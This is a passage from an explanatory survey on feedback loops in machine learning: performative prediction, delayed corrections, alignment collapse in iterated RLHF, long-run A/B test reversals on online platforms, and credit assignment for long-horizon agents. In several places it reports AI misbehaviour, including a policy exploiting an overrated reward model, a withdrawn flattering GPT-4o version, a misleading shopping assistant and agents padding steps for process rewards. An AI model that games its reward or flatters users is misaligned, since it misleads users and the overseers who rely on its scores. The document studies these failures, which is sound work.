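Wolf and colleagues' rounds seemed to be converging, but convergence isn't guaranteed in general, because each new model changes the data that will train the next one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. In their main example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

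Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that people produce when the bank uses a model with settings $\theta$. Retraining chooses the next settings to minimise the loss $\ell$, a measure of prediction error, on the data that the present model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The loop has settled when retraining returns the same settings. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will settle if

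$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The letters have new meanings here. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. The curvature $\gamma$ is how strongly the loss rises as the model's settings move away from the best ones. Each round multiplies the distance from the settled point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance. If it is 0.9, this can take 44 rounds, and if it is 1 or more, the loop may never settle.

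A loop that never settles is easy to construct. Suppose a traffic app predicts whether a road will be busy, and every driver believes it. If the app predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is empty. Retrained on that result, the app predicts an empty road, so every driver takes it and there is a jam. In Perdomo and colleagues' version of this example, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever because a tiny change in the model can reverse the outcome.

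Retraining can also settle on a bad result. If the bank's high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted, retraining will find no error and leave the rates unchanged, and the customer will be no better off. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error once its own influence counts. In one example, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. When the natural effect and the prediction's influence are both set to 0.2, retraining settles on a slope of 0.25, but the lowest error is at 0.33. The optimal model makes more extreme predictions because these push the coin towards more predictable results. Their theorem shows that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but this concerns only accuracy, not whether the model's influence is good for anyone.

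The convergence result also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. DAgger also keeps its old data, as did the best version of Wolf and colleagues' loop.

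### Corrections based on old reports

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, so the bank sees the full effect of each model before it trains the next. When effects take time to appear, a developer may be correcting an error that an earlier correction has already fixed. A simple equation illustrates this. It is an illustration only and not a finding about AI systems:

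$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the error in round $t$, which might be positive when an assistant is too agreeable, for example, and negative when it is too harsh. The developer corrects a fraction $k$ of the reported error, but the report is $d$ rounds old.

With $k = 0.5$ and no delay, the error halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Now suppose the error has been 1 for some time and the reports are four rounds old. The first two corrections bring the error to 0, but the reports still show 1, so the developer keeps making the assistant harsher, and by round 6 the error is −1.75. When the reports eventually show the harshness, the developer overcorrects the other way. Although each correction is in the right direction for the report it is based on, the error reaches about 2.9 in round 15 and −4.7 in round 23.

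The swings die out only if $k$ is below $2\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\big)$, which gives these limits:

| Age of the reports, in rounds | Limit on $k$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.18 |

The last row roughly describes a team that retrains every week on a 60-day outcome. With reports four rounds old, the developer would have to keep $k$ to about 0.08 to avoid any overshoot, and the error would eventually shrink by only a fifth per round. Retraining more often doesn't help by itself, because the same report is then more rounds old. A developer who tracked the corrections not yet reflected in the reports could safely make larger ones, but this requires predicting what each correction will do. Early signs like those Spotify uses would also help, if accurate, by making the reports more current.

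### When the policy trains its own judge

In iterated RLHF, people compare answers written by the policy, and the reward model retrains on those comparisons before it judges the policy again. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop can make a policy worse. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, so the next retraining batch is full of them. Even if the reward model learns that these answers are bad, the policy has moved on to another kind that the reward model has barely seen. The researchers call the resulting decline alignment collapse.

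They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads and the reward model follows. A leader that took the response into account would maximise more than its present score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \langle \bar g_r,\, \mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$$

The first term is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the second term, $\mathcal{I}$ describes how training on that answer would change the reward model, and $\bar g_r$ is the direction of change that would raise the policy's average score. Their product is the future reward that the policy gains or loses by changing the reward model. Ordinary iterated RLHF omits the second term.

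Gauthier and colleagues propose putting it back, in a method called foresighted policy optimization (FPO). The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they use an approximation:

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\rVert^2$$

$U$ is the answer's true value, and the last factor measures how easily training on this answer would change its score. If the reward model scores an answer 8 when its true value is 5, the term is negative and the policy learns to avoid that answer. If the reward model scores it 3, the term is positive. Since nobody knows $U$ in practice, a second version uses the change in the answer's score after the reward model's latest update. A falling score suggests that the answer was overrated.

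FPO takes nearly the opposite approach to MONA. MONA removes the policy's incentive to influence later rewards, while FPO adds one, on the assumption that retraining will make the reward model more accurate. That assumption fails if the people who provide the comparisons are mistaken. If raters believe a false claim that a television has 8K resolution, their comparisons will raise the claim's score at the next update, and FPO would then give it a bonus.

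The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, over 500 rounds of one prompt each. Another model then compared the answers to 817 questions designed to lead models to repeat falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against ordinary iterated RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without them, against ordinary iterated RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

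The version in the first row queried the source of true preferences about every candidate answer, which ordinary RLHF did not, so some of its lead may come from the extra information. The practical version's result has a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test, or about 0.057 on a two-sided one. The "true preferences" were a crude substitute for human ones, because they came from a frozen copy of the same small model, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The researchers used one fixed random seed and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

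Their smaller simulations help show when collapse happens. A reward model with two layers of 32 units stayed far from the best result, but one with two layers of 256 units mostly avoided collapse without FPO. The smaller model also mostly avoided collapse without FPO when it kept training on every sample collected since the start, but keeping only the last 500 did not reliably help. Their theory, like Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, requires a bowl-shaped loss, but the loss did not have that shape at any of the 81 points they measured during training.

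These results fit those of Wolf and colleagues, whose loop improved over four rounds when they kept all the data. A developer worried about collapse could try using a larger reward model and keeping all the comparisons before changing the training objective. Neither study shows how often collapse occurs in commercial systems, which use human raters and far larger reward models.

### Learning from edits and interventions

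Users already produce corrections much like the ones DAgger uses. When someone rewrites an assistant's draft email, or takes control of a robot arm that is about to knock over a glass, they supply a better action in a situation the system itself created. DAgger allows for this kind of shared control, since the expert can choose some of the actions during data collection, and fewer in later rounds. This keeps a poor early policy from spending time in situations that a better one would never reach, although Ross and colleagues found that giving the policy full control after the first round often works best.

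An edit is easy to train on because the draft and the user's version form a matched pair, which a method such as DPO can use as a comparison. OpenClaw-RL extracts a looser correction from ordinary conversation by turning the user's next message into a hint. An intervention on a robot is harder to interpret. The operator's actions show how to recover, but the robot probably made the mistake a few seconds earlier, and the recording doesn't mark when.

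The larger difficulty is that an output nobody corrects may still be wrong. DAgger's expert labels every situation the policy reaches, but users correct only the errors they see. Suppose that out of every 1,000 draft emails, 50 contain an obvious error, such as the wrong name, and 20 contain a hidden one, such as a plausible but incorrect date. Users fix the 50 and send the 20 unchanged. If each round of training halves the obvious errors and leaves the hidden ones alone, after five rounds users are editing fewer than 2 drafts in 1,000. Edits have fallen by 97% but errors by only 69%, and users miss almost all the errors that remain. If the developer also counts unedited drafts as good, training will reinforce the hidden errors.

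### Whether people notice errors in time

The experiments on reward models provide little evidence about this difficulty. Gao, Wolf, Aouad and Gauthier, each working with colleagues, replaced human judges with a model whose preferences defined the right answer. This is a reasonable way to study what happens after somebody reports an error, but such a judge cannot be fooled. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random mistakes to the labels, but random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, unlike the errors that result when a false claim persuades most raters.

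In Liang and colleagues' study, users initially rated the misleading shopping assistant as highly as the better one, so a correction loop based on those first ratings would not have detected the problem.

Rare errors can also go unnoticed, even when raters would recognise them. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000 and raters look at 1,000 conversations per round, each round has a 90% chance of containing no example. After four rounds, the chance that nobody has seen one is still 67%. A service with a million conversations a day would give that advice about 100 times a day.

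Once someone notices an error, the developer can often undo the software change, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Wolf and colleagues' results favour this kind of full reset over training the damaged model further. But restoring the old model does not return a customer's money or reverse a medical decision. In these cases DAgger's $u$ is large, and the theory guarantees no improvement over plain imitation.

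An error that changes a system's users can stop the loop from correcting it. Once the feed has made its user prefer angry posts to calm ones, retraining on that user's latest clicks would select angry posts again. The loop would then have settled, by Perdomo and colleagues' definition.

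## How often short-run and long-run effects disagree on online platforms

Hindsight, surrogates and repeated correction all take time or money, and a company gains little from them if the first week's results usually show whether a change will help or harm in the long run. Most of the specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together for their August 2026 paper did not see reversals, where a change helps in the short run and harms in the long run or the other way round, as a common problem. The specialists thought published work makes reversals look more common than they are, because a reversal is more interesting to write about. They expected reversals mainly from changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments.

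The limited company records available support this view. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. In the Netflix study by Zhang and colleagues, the two-week and two-month results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, and no variant that looked good at two weeks was significantly harmful at 63 days.

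A change to a platform has an immediate effect, which appears as soon as people see the new version, and often a learned effect, which builds up as experience changes their habits. The overall effect reverses only if the learned effect runs the other way and is larger, so reversals might be rare. Suppose a search page shows two ads, users click each one 5% of the time, and a click earns \$1. The page earns 10 cents per search, and adding a third ad raises this to 15 cents. If users find the ads disappointing and their click rate drops to 4%, the page still earns 12 cents. The click rate would have to fall by more than a third before the extra ad lost money.

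### Reversals that companies have reported

The best-documented reversals began with a small immediate effect, which a learned effect can overturn more easily. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe two of them in a review, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Both involve quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for example by estimating whether a headline is clickbait.

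Facebook used fewer of these scores to rank posts for a random group of users. The biggest effect came from switching off the scores for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, the group was more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years it was less active than users with the normal ranking. The one-month results alone would have given Facebook a reason to remove these scores for everyone. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that misleading headlines get clicks immediately, while users' disappointment builds up slowly.

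The one-month result comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later drop. Facebook probably changed its normal ranking during those two years, so the later comparison may partly reflect improvements that the test group never received.

YouTube did roughly the opposite when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, gave this account in a 2017 business book, without a margin of error. The pattern still closely matches the Facebook case, with a small early movement in the wrong direction and a later one in the right direction.

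Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately made its results less relevant for some users. These users put more effort into rewording their searches to finish the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This is a disagreement between two measures rather than a reversal of one, but it could similarly mislead a company that counted extra searches as a sign of interest. YouTube accepted a similar trade-off in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and began to include watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term.

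Cutting notifications can also have opposite effects in the short and long run. In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent people only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Probably each notification brings in a few visits, but people who get too many learn to ignore them all. Some cuts involve no such trade-off. Instagram switched from choosing notifications by how likely people were to click to choosing them by how much activity each one would add (Meta, 2022). Someone who is about to open the app anyway may well click on a notification, so a notification can have a high click rate without adding any activity. With the new model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline.

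The short-run and long-run results of a pricing test can disagree even when customers don't change their habits. Airbnb found that its tests had lead-day bias because the best price for a night depends on how far away that night is. Suppose a new pricing rule keeps prices high until a week before the stay and then cuts them. A two-week test in spring would count the summer bookings lost to the high prices but not the last-minute sales that might replace them, so a profitable rule could look like a failure. In games, specialists worry that charging players more raises revenue only until enough of them leave. Sigerson and colleagues cite no public test of that pattern, so the evidence for it is the specialists' own experience.

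### How Google separated learned effects from immediate ones

People who keep clicking on poor ads may learn to ignore ads, while people who see good ones may start to click more. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness, and developed a way to measure them on Google's search pages. They also describe the method in a blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

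The team measured the learned effect by comparing groups that were seeing the same version on the same day. Running an A/B test for several months and tracking the gap between the groups had failed, because the learned effect was often much smaller than the immediate one, and the immediate one varied with the seasons and with other updates to the system. The team found it practically impossible to remove that variation with a statistical model.

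In the simpler design, one group sees the usual ads for a few months while another sees, say, more ads. Then both see the usual ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from their earlier experience, because they now see the same thing. The drawback is that the researchers learn nothing until the months are over.

A second design gives a reading every day. One fixed group sees the heavier ad load throughout. Each day, the researchers also draw a new random sample from a large pool of users who normally see the usual ads, and show that sample the heavier load for one day. Both groups see the same number of ads, but only the fixed group has had time to get used to them. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used a similar design and wrote the learned effect on the click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed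 ads that people click, as

$$\Delta_{\text{CTR}} = \frac{\text{CTR}_{\text{fixed}} - \text{CTR}_{\text{random}}}{\text{CTR}_{\text{random}}}$$

If people in the fixed group click on 4.5% of ads and people in the random sample click on 5%, the learned effect is −10%.

Google applied its method to ten changes in ad load and ranking. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, and exponential curves with the same learning rate described all ten paths reasonably well. Hohnhold and colleagues concluded that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove this shift. They measured quality by the ad's relevance and how good the page it linked to was.

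This let them build a model, a kind of surrogate index, that predicts the long-term response from measures available in a short test. Its data have the advantage of coming from experiments, but each data point required a study of about three months, so even Google had very few. The team kept the model simple because a complicated one could easily have fitted chance patterns. They also warned that the standard check, which holds back some studies and predicts them from the rest, can overstate the model's accuracy when several studies tested similar changes. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but the team found changes to the page's visual design much harder to model.

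Google used the findings to change its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, after finding strong learned effects on smartphones. According to the blog post, this was good for both users and the business. The team concluded that short tests might well suggest that more ads bring in more money, but that this is wrong in the long run.

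LinkedIn's results were less dramatic. Its feed normally kept ads at least six positions apart, and the researchers tried minimum gaps from three to nine, with about a million members in each fixed group. Members gradually became less likely to click on ads when they saw more of them, and more likely when they saw fewer. But over about three months, the learned effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate ones. Most of the learned effects were still growing when the researchers wrote up the results, so the difference between short-run and long-run effects may be larger. LinkedIn also changed only the spacing of its ads and held their quality constant, although quality was the factor that mattered most at Google.

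### Effects that keep their sign but change in size

A change in the size of an effect can lead a company to the wrong decision even if the sign stays the same. Pinterest added badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. The badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A team choosing between badges and a feature with a steady 4% gain would have picked badges based on the early figures and ended up with the smaller gain.

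Novelty explains some of this shrinking. The specialists agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often such effects change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

Other effects grow over time. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this gain grew over a test of more than four months. The specialists estimate that the effect of some social media ranking changes on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If such an effect follows an exponential curve like those at Google, it reaches about 28% of its final size by the end of a two-week test and about 88% by the end of a three-month test.

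Changes in advertising can take even longer to have their full effect. At Pandora, the internet radio service, the effects of a change in ad load after one year could be more than double those after two months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* analyses an 18-month experiment that varied the number of ads per hour for more than seven million Pandora users. The effect on how much people listened took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months. If extra ads persuade some people to pay for an ad-free service and drive others to listen less, a six-month test will measure the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening, which can distort a decision based on the test.

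### How far to trust the finding that reversals are rare

Most of the specialists work for the platforms, which would prefer their short tests to be reliable. The specialists also know of unpublished results, so their opinion deserves some weight. However, the two workshop papers are not independent, because they share several authors and the newer one takes its account of the Facebook ranking test and the YouTube test from the older one.

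The length of the tests is a bigger problem. Sigerson and colleagues could name only about seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. One of Facebook's two reversals took a year to appear, and the other took two. Netflix's 63-day window would have been too short to detect either, even with more tests.

Requiring statistical significance can also hide reversals. Under Microsoft's standard, a reversal counts only if the early and late results are both significant. Suppose a change raises activity by 0.4% at first and lowers it by 0.4% later, but the company's test can detect only effects above 1%. Neither result is likely to be significant, so the company probably won't record a reversal. The Netflix study also counted a variant as worth launching only if its effect was positive and statistically significant, so small effects could have changed sign unnoticed.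 Each small effect matters less, but a company that launches hundreds of changes a year can accumulate many of them.

No one can work out a rate of reversals from the published cases either. Surprising results are more likely to be published, which makes reversals look more common than they are. Companies also mostly reserve long tests for their most important changes, so nobody knows how the thousands of ordinary ones would have turned out. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a systematic catalogue of how effects develop.

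Short tests also underrepresent infrequent users, because a one-week test includes nearly everyone who uses an app daily but misses many who open it once a month. At LinkedIn, daily users adjusted quickly to the new number of ads, while less active members changed more slowly and showed the largest long-term effects. A short test would therefore be least accurate at predicting the later behaviour of the members it was most likely to miss.

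Almost all of these experiments leave out the people who supply the content. If YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos for a small random group of users, the people who make those videos have little reason to change anything. If it demotes them for everyone, some will make different videos, an effect that a long test on users alone would miss. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who co-wrote the 2024 review, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that publishers had complained to Meta about its incentives, which led them to publish things they weren't proud of.

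The long-run outcomes in this evidence are also measures of activity or revenue, taken later. A change that kept people on an app but made them miserable could look like a success in both the short run and the long run in every test described here.

### Why rare reversals matter when a system optimises

The specialists were mainly judging product changes that a team had designed and proposed for testing. An optimiser, such as a ranking model or a reinforcement learning algorithm, searches a far larger set of options for whatever scores highest on the early measure. If the options whose effects later reverse also have unusually high early scores, the optimiser will select them.

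Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes, and only 20 of them are tricks that raise clicks now and reduce activity later. The early effects of the 980 ordinary changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tricks have the same spread but a mean of 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the method of selection:

| Rule for choosing changes | Ordinary changes chosen | Tricks chosen | Share that reverse |
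|---|---|---|---|
| Any early effect above 0 | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| Only early effects above 3 | 1.3 | 10 | 88% |

Reversals would be rare if a company launched every change with a positive early result, but common if a system kept only the highest scorers from the same list, because most of those would be tricks that improve the early result and hurt the long-run one.

This would happen on a real feed only if the posts with the highest early scores were unusually bad, and there is some evidence that they are. Many participants in the 2024 workshop reported that posts with higher predicted engagement tend to be of lower quality, especially for political and health content. In an internal Facebook survey, users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had very high reach, especially in the top 1% or 2%. When Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021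 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of the entries failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or had copied the content.

Data from a live feed can exaggerate this pattern. If a platform ranks posts by both engagement and quality, it shows a low-quality post only when that post is very engaging, so engagement and quality will look opposed among the posts people see even if they are unrelated overall. Cunningham and colleagues point out this problem, though their participants thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict. Low quality is also different from a later loss of users, and only the tests by Facebook and YouTube link the two directly.

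The strongest evidence that short-run and long-run effects often agree comes from comparisons with chronological feeds. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Several platforms told the 2024 workshop that users with such feeds had lower retention for months or years. Optimising an early signal therefore seems to raise later activity on the whole, although the normal feeds in these comparisons also used quality scores and other corrections. The reversals occur when the system gains a little extra engagement by showing something worse.

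Specialists broadly agree on which kinds of change to watch, so a company can concentrate its long tests on those. Acting on the results is harder. Cunningham and colleagues say teams typically decide on launches after one or two weeks but measure their progress over six to 12 months. Facebook's quality rules took up to two years to show their benefit, and Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse numbers now for a gain that far away.

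## Assigning credit when the reward comes late

Reinforcement learning on a late reward starts with less information than a long A/B test, in which the company knows what it changed between two versions of a service. A shopping agent may make a hundred choices before a customer ends up with a good television, and the reward shows only that the whole attempt went well. Credit assignment means working out which of those choices helped, and it generally gets harder as attempts get longer.

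### How noise builds up

Suppose an attempt has $T$ steps, and each step adds independent noise of variance 1 to the total reward. A developer wants to know whether one choice at the first step is better than another by 0.1. The developer runs $n$ trials with each choice and compares the average totals. Each total has a noise variance of $T$, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of $2T/n$. To find the effect with 80% power at the 5% significance level, it has to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84):

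$$0.1 = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2T}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 2T\left(\frac{2.80}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}570\,T$$

The developer needs about 1,570 trials per option with one step and about 157,000 with 100 steps. Nearly all of the extra trials are needed to average out noise from steps unrelated to the choice.

A discount factor reduces the noise by giving later steps less weight, but it also shrinks late effects. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total over 100 steps has a noise variance of about 44 instead of 100. If the better choice pays off immediately, the developer needs about 68,000 trials per option. If it pays off at the last step, discounting cuts the effect from 0.1 to 0.037, and the developer needs about 500,000 trials per option.

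Real tasks rarely fit this model exactly. Zhang cautions that training noise does not grow in the same proportion to length on every task. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, for instance, its variance can't exceed 0.25 however long the task is. With such a reward, long tasks are hard because a single step usually changes the chance of success only slightly. Detecting a step that raises the success rate from 50% to 60% takes fewer than 400 attempts per option, but detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000.

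### Replacing the future with an estimate

The usual way to reduce the noise is to stop relying on the whole total. The algorithm learns a value function $V(s)$, which estimates the future reward from each situation $s$, and judges an action by the immediate reward $r_t$ plus the change in the estimate:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is called bootstrapping because the algorithm learns partly from its own estimates. In the 100-step example, a perfect estimate of the expected reward after the first step would remove the noise of the other 99 steps, and 1,570 trials would again be enough.

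Using a value function introduces bias. Suppose one choice is better than another by 0.10. If the value function underrates the situation that the better choice leads to by 0.15, that choice will look 0.05 worse, and more trials will only make the wrong answer look more certain. A value function is a kind of surrogate and can fail as other surrogates do. Real outcomes correct it, but slowly. If each update looks only one step ahead, a reward at step 100 may need up to 100 rounds of updates before it affects the estimate for step 1.

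Developers can also choose a compromise. Generalised advantage estimation, which is common in PPO, adds up the later values of $\delta$ with weights that shrink at each step:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the next change, so it has little noise but depends heavily on the value function. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the actual later rewards minus the starting estimate, so the result includes all the noise in those rewards.

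### Why a slow report costs less than tangled causes

If the reward for a recommendation takes 60 days to arrive but can clearly be traced to that recommendation, the developer still needs only 1,570 trials per option and gets the results 60 days later.

Bandit theory gives an upper bound on the reward a system loses because feedback is delayed. Suppose a system chooses between two options once a day, and the worse one yields $\Delta$ less reward on average. Without delay, a good algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the better option, grows roughly in proportion to $\log(n)/\Delta$ over $n$ days. Joulani, György and Szepesvári showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that delay adds to this regret instead of multiplying it. With two options and a delay of $d$ days, it adds at most about $d\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 0.1 and the delay is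 60 days, the system loses at most about 6 extra units of reward, no matter how long it runs.

This assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. If rewards can change arbitrarily from day to day, the delay increases regret throughout. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2016 that, with $K$ options, the best achievable regret then rises from about $\sqrt{Kn}$ to about $\sqrt{(K+d)n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10 options and a 60-day delay, regret is about 2.6 times as high, still far less than the hundredfold increase in trials that 100 noisy steps caused.

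Both results require a system to match each piece of feedback to one choice. Spotify's impatient bandits do this by linking 60 days of listening to the show the listener discovered. Retention can't be matched to any one recommendation, so a recommender trained on it has to deal with both the delay and the many recommendations that may have contributed.

### Three ways to divide up a reward

Suppose an agent has to buy an 8K television in an online shop, and succeeds in 40% of its attempts. One successful attempt has five steps and ends with a reward of 1. The table shows how three methods would treat that attempt. The chances of success are invented, and in practice a developer would have to estimate them.

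| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Redistributed reward | Hindsight ratio | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for 8K televisions | 0.50 | +0.10 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2. Open a 4K model | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3. Go back to the results | 0.50 | +0.10 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4. Open another model and confirm 8K | 0.80 | +0.30 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 5. Buy it | 1.00 | +0.20 | 1.25 | 1 |

Reward redistribution goes back to RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019. They trained a second model to predict the final reward from the steps so far, and gave each step the change in that prediction:

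$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1})$$

If the predictions match the chances in the table, confirming the resolution gets a credit of 0.30 and opening the 4K model gets −0.10. The credits add up to 0.60, which is the final reward minus the 0.40 that the model predicted at the start. Opening the wrong page and going back cancel out, so the agent gains nothing by wandering. Newer methods use the same principle. In SPA-RL, a method for language models that Zhang describes, a small network estimates progress at each step, and the increase in that estimate becomes the reward.

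Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, works backwards from the outcome. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ be the same probability among attempts that go on to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

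Suppose the agent opens the right television's page from the list of results 30% of the time overall, but 48% of the time in successful attempts. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.6, which equals 0.80 divided by 0.50. A ratio above 1 means success is more likely when the agent takes that action. The algorithm multiplies the final reward by the ratio, so step 4 counts twice as much as step 2.

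Process rewards score each step separately. The scores can come from people, from a language model acting as a judge, or from a process reward model trained on such judgements. In mathematics, developers can produce the scores automatically. A method called Math-Shepherd generates several completions of the solution from each step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. With a threshold of one half, only step 2 in the table would get a 0.

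Adding up process scores can encourage padding, since an agent gets another 1 each time it returns to the list of results. PURE, a 2025 method, values each position by the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum of those scores. In the example, the scores from the start add up to 4, and more clicks could raise that sum, but the lowest score would still be 0 because of the 4K page.

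Process rewards are harder to apply to agents than to mathematics, because nobody can tell whether a search was useful until the results appear. SWEET-RL, a method from Meta, addresses this by training a judge with access to information the agent lacks: the correct answer and the rest of the attempt.

### What past attempts cannot reveal

Dividing up a reward among an agent's actions requires some idea of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Records of past attempts don't always provide that information, and Zhang proves that they can leave it unclear even whether an action helped or hurt.

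A payment page with two buttons illustrates the proof. The shop's server is in one of two states, which the records don't show. The agent happens to press the left button whenever the server is in state one and the right button whenever it is in state two, and every purchase succeeds. The left button might always work while the right one works only in state two, or the right button might always work while the left one works only in state one. Both cases would produce the same records, so no method that uses only the records can tell which button is better.

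A developer can settle the question by restoring the same state and trying both buttons. This is practical in a simulated shop, though resetting an environment can take seconds to minutes. It is usually impossible on a live website.

A single attempt can also make a sensible decision look bad. If the listing didn't give the television's resolution, opening the page was the right way to find out, but step 2 still loses 0.10. Zhang notes that most current methods don't distinguish a poor decision from a lack of information. The bad luck should average out, but this again takes more trials.

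### How GRPO treats an agent's steps

Much recent work on language-model agents starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO normally needs a value function, and for a large language model this can mean training a second network of similar size. GRPO avoids the second network by having the agent attempt each task several times and comparing the results:

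$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 10 attempts to buy the television succeed, $\mu$ is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is 0.49. Every step of a successful attempt gets +1.22, including the click on the 4K model. Every step of a failed attempt gets −0.82, even if the agent found the right television and made its only mistake at the checkout.

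This crude method can still work because a useless click turns up in failed attempts as well as successful ones, so its rewards and penalties tend to cancel over many groups. Long tasks need more groups, and the noise can push the agent into bad habits before it averages out. In RAGEN, a 2025 study that Zhang discusses, agents trained on whole-attempt rewards fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions. If every attempt in a group fails, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

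### What the 2026 methods change

Several methods from 2026 keep GRPO's score for the whole attempt and add a separate score for each step. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses the agent's own language model to estimate the hindsight ratio. HCAPO includes the successful result in the prompt, and the model calculates how probable each of the agent's actions would be given that result. Actions that score above the attempt's average get extra credit. The model only has to score existing text, so this takes about 8% of the training time. A safeguard removes negative step scores from successful attempts, so the click on the 4K model would get no extra credit but would keep its +1.22.

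HCAPO departs from the theory by dividing by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt. The true ratio divides by the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome, so it can't be much above 1 for an action the agent would almost certainly have taken anyway. HCAPO may still give such an action a large bonus.

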